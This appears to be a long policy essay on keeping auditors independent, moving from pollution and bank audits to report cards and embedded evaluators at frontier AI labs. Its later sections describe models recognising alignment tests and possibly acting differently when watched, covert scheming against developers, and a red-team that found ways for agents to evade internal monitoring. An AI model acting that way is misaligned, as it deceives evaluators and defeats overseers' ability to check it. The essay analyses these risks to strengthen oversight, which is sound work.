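Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat ran an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. They gave some officers more freedom to buy routine supplies without approval from the government's monitors. Prices fell by about 9% with no loss of quality, and they fell most where the monitor had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

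### Why the results differ

Competition is probably the most important difference. In the Italian restricted auctions that Coviello and colleagues studied, officials had to invite at least 15 firms, while in Hungary they had to invite only three. An official who wants a friend to win can easily find two other firms that will submit high bids, but finding 14 is much harder. Decarolis and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing Italian auctions that had enough invited bidders with those that had too few.

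The effect of discretion also depends on which check it removes. The Pakistani officers were freed from monitors who were slow and had their own reasons for delay, while the Hungarian agencies were freed from holding an open auction. Taking power from a bad monitor can save money even if the officials who receive it are imperfect. The Pakistani officers also bought everyday goods whose prices are easy to compare, so an inflated bill would have been easy to notice.

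The choice of data may explain some of the gap too. Coviello and colleagues left out road projects because too many had values just under the limit, and they suggest that a road is easier to split into two contracts than a building. This was good statistical practice, but it removed the projects in which officials were most likely to be avoiding the rules. Their favourable results for buildings may not apply to purchases that a buyer can split.

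A city can avoid a compulsory tender for AI software by splitting the purchase, for example by buying 50 licences in March and 50 more in June so that each order stays under the price threshold. It can prevent this by applying the threshold to everything it expects to pay one vendor over a year or two, including paid features that the vendor switches on later.

For a panel that uses interviews, the Italian and Hungarian results suggest limiting discretion over who competes and allowing more over what to ask. The city could require at least four bidders at the interview stage, or a written explanation if fewer qualify, and let the panel decide which claims to pursue. An official who wanted to help Bidder A with easy questions would then have to ask them in front of colleagues, and three rival bidders would see the record.

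### When the auditor works for the polluter

A third-party auditor may have no say in which company it examines and still have a strong reason to please that company. Gujarat also has a system of private environmental audits, which its High Court created in 1996. Each of the more polluting plants had to hire an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured the pollution and filled in a standard report for the Board.

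The system had several formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could withdraw the certificate of any auditor that filed a false report. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and everyone involved told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking the measurements.

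Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. They changed four things:

- **Selection.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
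- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

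The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

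The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Their readings clustered just below the limit, but back-checks showed that the true readings were widely spread. This ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were saving money by cleaning up only as much as they had to. The auditors also reported too few very low readings, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent a pass than to measure a clean chimney.

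Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and 39% of the dust readings at the reformed plants were still in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

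These auditors measured physical quantities in standard units, compared them with a published limit and recorded them on a fixed form. Few scored checklists leave less room for opinion, but a captured auditor could still write down a different number from the one measured. A buyer therefore does not make an auditor independent by replacing interviews with figures.

A regulator could look for the same pattern in AI audits. If a rule required 80% accuracy and most audits reported between 80% and 84%, the regulator should order back-checks before drawing any conclusion. Regulators should also back-check New York's published audits of hiring tools, nearly all of which reported ratios above 0.8.

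### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Plants under the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a unit based on how much readings vary from plant to plant). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

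The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, apparently because plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. According to the Board's own records, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

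The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. The report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) recommended that the Board assign auditors at random, hire outsiders to back-check them and fix their fees. In January 2015 the Board adopted random assignment and checks on auditors' work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the research.

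### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the reforms together, so it cannot show what each would have achieved alone. But the three-year limit on working for the same plant applied throughout, so rotation alone had not kept the ordinary auditors honest. Reported pollution at the reformed plants also jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

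The parts probably also depend on each other. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant will choose a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but nobody checks the work, the auditor can take a bribe or skip the inspection. Without checks, higher pay also goes to dishonest auditors.

Back-checks work best on auditors with many clients. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor with ten audits a year has an 89% chance of facing at least one. An AI auditor with three audits a year has only a 49% chance. To raise that to 89%, the regulator would have to back-check about half of the audits.

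The bonus is harder to copy, though it suits an audit that calculates error rates, because a second team can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. An AI regulator should also average the size of the errors and ignore their direction. The Gujarat formula averaged the signed differences, so a reading that was too low for one pollutant could cancel out one that was too high for another.

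However, there is no objectively correct answer to whether a lab has adequate human oversight. An auditor whose bonus depends on agreeing with a second auditor has an incentive to guess what the second auditor thinks. For questions like this, it is safer to pay both auditors a flat fee and publish both opinions.

### Who pays auditors elsewhere

The Gujarat experiment took place in one state with weak supervision of auditors, so the size of its effects may differ elsewhere. Other industries show a similar bias, though. Raji and colleagues cite studies of car emissions tests, in which drivers chose lenient garages when they could and were less likely to return to one that had failed them. They report similar problems in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and financial audits.

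Auditors may also be lenient with a client because they hope to sell it other services. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them, but another found no such effect on the quality of experts' reports for companies facing a takeover. In every case Raji and colleagues surveyed where the company chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor also needed official accreditation, and Gujarat's auditors were certified too.

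Early AI audits had some of the same problems. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped decide what questions the auditors would ask in its "cooperative audit". Its competitor HireVue controlled the scope of an audit it had commissioned and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read the results. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. Software firms that sell both audit preparation and access to the auditor, as Delve did, add another conflict of interest.

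### What long familiarity does

An assessor can come to favour a company without any financial motive. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient when they had inspected the supplier before. Another study found that credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt with the client directly. Interviews may carry the same risk, because they require direct contact between the assessor and the company.

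Bank supervision offers the best natural comparison. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them and give each bank an overall rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The law sets the timetable, so a bank cannot choose to be examined by the friendlier one. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank.

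Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government help they had received, so the leniency probably did not come only from a better understanding of local business.

The study found no support for the theory that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. The difference had more to do with the weight each side gave to the local economy and, to some extent, with their resources. A state official may hesitate to downgrade a bank that lends to half the employers in town. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how long examiners had known a bank, so their results show the effect of closeness to a place and its interests more than the effect of long acquaintance. They also show that using the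 same five-point scale did not make the two regulators equally strict.

Familiarity was a more obvious problem at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, working alongside the people they supervised. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim concluded in a confidential report that they had been too deferential to the banks. He also blamed the New York Fed's culture, in which examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers softened findings until everybody could agree on them.

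Beim relied largely on interviews after a disaster, when people look for somebody to blame, and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices. The report is still useful because it describes two weaknesses: examiners deferred to bankers, and they were afraid to challenge their own managers. Moving examiners to another bank every few years might make them less deferential to bankers, but it would not make them more willing to challenge their managers. To address that weakness, an agency has to keep each examiner's original findings on file and record who changed them.

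### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Familiarity | Each newcomer has to learn the company's systems |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | A poor match between auditor and product |
| Pooled fees | The client's power over the auditor's income | A levy, and somebody to run it |
| Cooling-off periods | Leniency in the hope of a job | Fewer people willing to become auditors |
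| Second opinions | Most kinds of leniency, if the second assessor is independent | Extra fees and wider access to secrets |

**Rotation.** The evidence for rotation is mixed. American law requires the partner who leads a company's financial audit to step aside after a fixed period. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change. But auditors get better as they learn how a company works. Suppose it takes six weeks to learn an AI company's systems and ten weeks to do the audit. Each audit then takes 16 weeks if the auditor changes every year, but averages 12 if the same auditor stays for three years. Annual rotation adds a third to the work, and most of the extra time is spent asking questions that the company has already answered.

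**Random assignment.** Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it is expensive to get to know a client. Conflicts of interest can also shrink an already small field of auditors. If six firms can audit a product and three have sold consulting to its vendor, only the other three can be drawn. A vendor could even disqualify a strict auditor by hiring it for a small consulting job. A regulator can prevent this by barring every firm on its list from selling other services to companies the firm may have to audit.

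Suppose 20 vendors pool their fees in a fund that pays for a $60,000 audit of each vendor and for the regulator to back-check four of them at $30,000 each. The total is $1.32 million, or $66,000 per vendor, which is 10% more than the audits alone. A vendor can no longer save money by finding an auditor who skips the tests. The fund needs an independent manager, because vendors who controlled it together could cut off a strict auditor's income as easily as one vendor can.

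Cooling-off periods stop an assessor from joining a company for some time after assessing it. They are awkward in AI because many of the people who understand advanced systems have worked for the companies that build them, and may want to again. A two-year ban on joining any AI company would probably put good people off auditing. A narrower rule could cover only companies the person had assessed in the past year, with pay during the ban. A similarly narrow rule for people moving from labs into auditing would let a former employee audit the lab's competitors, though a competitor may object.

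The bank ratings show the value of a second supervisor who answers to somebody else. In an AI audit, a second team could review only the three findings that matter most to the decision, using the same evidence and writing its own conclusion before reading the first team's. The second team has to be independent, but in a small field the two teams may be old friends or expect to work together next year.

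### What suits AI audit

For routine products such as hiring tools and customer-service chatbots, a regulator could copy most of the Gujarat package. The tests are fairly standard, a competent data scientist can learn to run them, and a second team can repeat them cheaply. Higher fees would also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors applied than the researchers had plants for.

Auditing the most advanced systems takes rarer skills, and a company may have to give the auditor access to its most valuable secrets. Drawing a new auditor by lot every year would waste much of what the last one learned. It might be better to assign a firm for three years, pay it from a pool, replace the team leader halfway through and have a second firm review the most important findings. This works only if the company cooperates, voluntarily or because a law requires it, so much depends on the terms that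 AI labs give outside evaluators.

A city buying a chatbot can manage with fewer safeguards. It can draw the panel from a list of trained officials, have each member declare past jobs and job applications, and bar members from scoring bids from companies they hope to join. The risk of favouritism grows once the contract starts. After three years, the permit staff will know the product better than anyone and may have become fond of the vendor's support team. When the contract comes up for renewal, they should supply the error logs and describe what went wrong, but someone who has never dealt with the vendor should lead the scoring.

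## Assessing frontier AI labs: public report cards and embedded evaluators

A city can test a chatbot on its own questions before paying for it. Outsiders who want to know how well a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) manages its risks have no contract to withhold and usually can't see its models during training. Some research groups respond by publishing report cards, which score labs mostly on public documents. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish some of what they find.

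### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, protects whistleblowers and publishes the instructions it gives its chatbots. They also include how its main model performs on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) run by outsiders.

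The institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. The experts could weight each indicator as they liked. The index averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

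The list of evidence is fixed, the domain grades are judgements, and a formula produces the total. The middle step requires people to combine many items in their heads, which they did badly in two of the three fraud experiments. Averaging several reviewers' grades should remove some of the error. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

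| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (maximum 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
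| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. A C+ is worth 2.3 points, and the results table seems to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 became a C, although the grade is a C+ in the report's text. Anthropic, at 2.66, missed a B- by 0.04.

Averaging also lets good grades offset bad ones. No company got better than a D+ in existential safety, the domain that covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. If the lowest domain grade set the overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

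The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered eight companies. For a later edition, the institute added Mistral and two indicators, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Anthropic's total barely changed between the editions, from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its domain grades changed. Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing from A- to B+, while the other four rose. Anthropic's actions probably explain some of these changes, but a reader can't tell how much, because a new reviewer had joined the panel and the reviewers were free to change how they weighted the evidence.

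### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team from Stanford and other universities publishes a narrower report card that measures only how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The 2024 edition was close to a pure scored checklist, with 100 one-point indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself and how people use it.

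The newest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic. An advisory board helps the team decide what to measure and how to compute the scores, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

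The index's makers face the same pull from industry as other assessors. One of them, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose this on the first page of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and state that all the scores were final before he took the job and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. xAI and the image generator Midjourney got 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. The article also reports that neither company shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

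The mix of companies explains a small part of the low average. The 11 companies other than xAI and Midjourney average about 45. The team also reconsiders its method for each edition, so the 18-point fall may not be entirely due to companies disclosing less.

The 2024 edition provides some evidence that a scored checklist can change behaviour. Companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If that information is true, this is real improvement rather than gaming, because the index measures disclosure.

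### Safer practice or fuller disclosure?

The transparency index does not claim to measure safety. A company could get full marks by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. Scores also vary with the type of customer. The four companies that sell only to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build their models, perhaps because corporate customers demand more documentation.

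The AI Safety Index tries to measure safety largely through what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also says it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework, which sets out how it will manage severe risks, rose from C+ to B- in one edition of the index. The same edition criticised the company for weakening a promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and provision for outside review. The higher grade may be fair on balance, but a company gaming the index would also write a longer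 document with a weaker promise.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had published little about how they treat whistleblowers. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation.

One rough test is to compare the grades for information sharing with those for current harms, the domain that depends least on what companies choose to reveal. Current harms includes benchmarks that outsiders can run and incidents that reporters and courts have uncovered. Across the nine companies, the two sets of letter grades have a correlation of about 0.8, so the more open companies do seem to have better records. But nine is a small sample, and a reviewer with a good general impression of a lab may have marked it up in both domains.

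Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are exceptions. Each got a D for information sharing but a C- for current harms, well above Meta, which shares slightly more. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected. A buyer who read only the overall grades would assume Meta's products were safer than Alibaba's, but the institute's evidence on current harms does not support that.

The institute replies that it chose indicators on which it could identify meaningful differences. It leaves out spending on protecting a model from theft, for instance, because companies rarely disclose it. It uses the survey to fill other gaps. But completing the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company gets some credit just for answering. xAI did not return the survey this time, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D.

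A low grade is therefore fairly good evidence that a company has given outsiders little reason to trust it, though a high grade is weaker evidence that the company is safe. The written comments are often more useful than the grades. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, but two reviewers said that OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own or deceive their developers.

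### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outsiders can test a lab's model directly instead of relying on the lab's documents. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some outside teams early versions of its models before release, and it describes the work as open-ended because the teams use their own methods. But the freedom to choose a method is of limited use if the evaluator sees only the model.

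Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* in 2026. One of the paper's three reasons for embedding evaluators in labs is that staff may use a model internally for months before release, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. Another is that the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every place where the model runs. The AI Safety Index found a case of both problems at OpenAI, which disclosed that external testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use.

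The third reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of tests. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in 4% × 5% = 0.2% of their tests, so they would underestimate the ordinary rate by a factor of 25. A fixed set of test questions is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a model may have seen similar questions in training. An evaluator inside the company can also read records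 of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations.

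| Lab and evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks from the company's models and practices | Employee-like, for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and records, for six people over four months | Redaction of confidential information; restrictions on using what staff say |
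| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded with their own analysis software | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
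| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts.

**Freedom to follow leads.** The METR team at Anthropic can use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who finds something odd in one system can therefore look for the cause in another, as an employee would. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the chosen training run.

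Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has more restricted access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, because readers will learn about it. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

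In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms break Altman's promise. He argues that the pilots fall short of employee-level access and that Goodfire's role looks like contract work. OpenAI presents the pilots as a first phase, and Transluce expects a second assessment with deeper access in early 2027, although it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

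**Publication and redaction.** Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will still read those results.

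An unusual rule also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

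The rule makes the evaluators look for a record, as a good interviewer should, and staff may talk more freely if their remarks won't appear in print. But some of the most useful things an insider knows are not in any log. For example, an engineer may say that a team felt pressure to pass a model.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free computing is a much smaller benefit than the audit fees that corrupted Gujarat's pollution reports. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a lab could use them to keep out an evaluator who asks difficult questions.

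According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors also give a lab time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers follow a similar practice so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The assessors' report should still describe the original problem, or readers will think the lab had none.

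Terms this varied are hard to compare, so Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation. If every embedded evaluator did the same, readers could at least compare how much each lab let its evaluators see. A checklist works well here because both sides can confirm facts such as whether OpenAI had to approve the staff or could redact the report.

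### Testing a lab's claims one by one

An evaluator with wide access could spend four months reading interesting documents without reaching a conclusion. A fixed checklist would avoid that but might miss the lab's worst problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the lab's own safety claims.

Constantin reports that OpenAI uses similar terms and defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. OpenAI wants several assessors to each examine the parts of its safety cases that match their expertise.

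Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
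3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model did reason about subversion, somebody would detect it.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that Apollo will examine these four areas at OpenAI and publish two reports. The claims work like checklist items because they are fixed in advance and either true or false. But they have no prescribed test method, so the evaluators can pursue any evidence their access allows.

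The third claim shows how demanding this can be. One confirmed attempt would falsify it, but an evaluator can't prove it by reading a sample of records. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 work sessions. An evaluator who checks 10,000 random sessions has a 63% chance of including at least one attempt, and would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the evaluator's software detects only half of the attempts, a 95% chance of detecting at least one requires about 60,000 sessions.

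The third claim therefore depends on the fourth. If nobody knows how often the software misses an attempt, finding none may mean only that the software is poor. A careful report would give the evidence for the third claim rather than just mark it as true. It would say, for example, that the evaluators found no attempts in 60,000 sessions, that their software caught half of the attempts they planted to test it, and that the real rate was therefore probably below one in 10,000.

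Claims can also be gamed, particularly if the lab writes them. For example, "Our monitors found no subversion in June" is easier to defend than "no model attempted subversion", but it establishes much less. Using the same four claims for every lab would prevent this and make the results easier to compare. The approach also covers only the risks that somebody thought to write a claim about. Apollo Research calls its principles a minimal starting point, and OpenAI says it wants assessors to find risks it may have missed. An evaluator could reserve some time for problems outside the claims.

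### What METR found inside Anthropic

The clearest published example of deep access so far comes from METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR began this work before Anthropic's October announcement. The speed-up matters because a company whose models improve faster has less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff about 15 times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR had used a similar mix of methods in an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, drawing on internal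 documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, an index that combines benchmark results, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

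METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It reached the figure by weighing a large amount of inconclusive evidence, without a formula, and another team might have reached a different figure from the same evidence.

The review also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

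The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, and it would have passed a checklist item asking whether the speed-up had reached two. A reader would still have learned more from "roughly two", as METR suggested. Graders compiling a public scorecard could not have detected the difference, because they see only the public statement.

A second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR, which had seen the same private evidence as Anthropic, disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. An outsider who had only a yes-or-no answer from Anthropic would not have known that the answer was open to dispute.

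In October 2026, METR also published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the test began. OpenAI reported the same month that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for internal monitoring, but a gap that the company has not published would not show up in it.

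### Readers still have to trust the evaluator

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's study of its research speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

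Anthropic's reason is believable, since details of how it trains models would be valuable to competitors. As a result, though, readers can't check the work of an embedded evaluator, who can check whether the company's statements are true. With a public scorecard, anyone can check the documents behind it, but not whether the company's statements are true.

That makes the evaluator's independence especially important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, for three reasons. First, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that many of these people would have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

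The published reviews partly address the first point. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about the threshold and told readers how much the company had redacted. A captured evaluator would probably have done neither. But METR might have softened other findings without outsiders being able to tell. A better test would be to give the same evidence to a second team with different ties.

The staffing objection was strong when Gyges made it in September. Examining one question at one company took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Six people with continuing access can do more, but they also have more to cover.

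Nobody has really answered the third objection. A bank can't send its examiners home, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both acting voluntarily. A lab that ended an evaluator's access after a critical report would attract bad publicity, which gives evaluators some protection, but less if the lab quietly approved fewer requests each year. Transluce's promise to publish refused requests addresses this gradual restriction more directly than a general promise of access does.

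A related objection is that an evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a company login and still ask the wrong questions. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself. Her point is still a good one, and it suggests that readers should judge an embedded review by the tests and records it describes, not by how many evaluators were on site.

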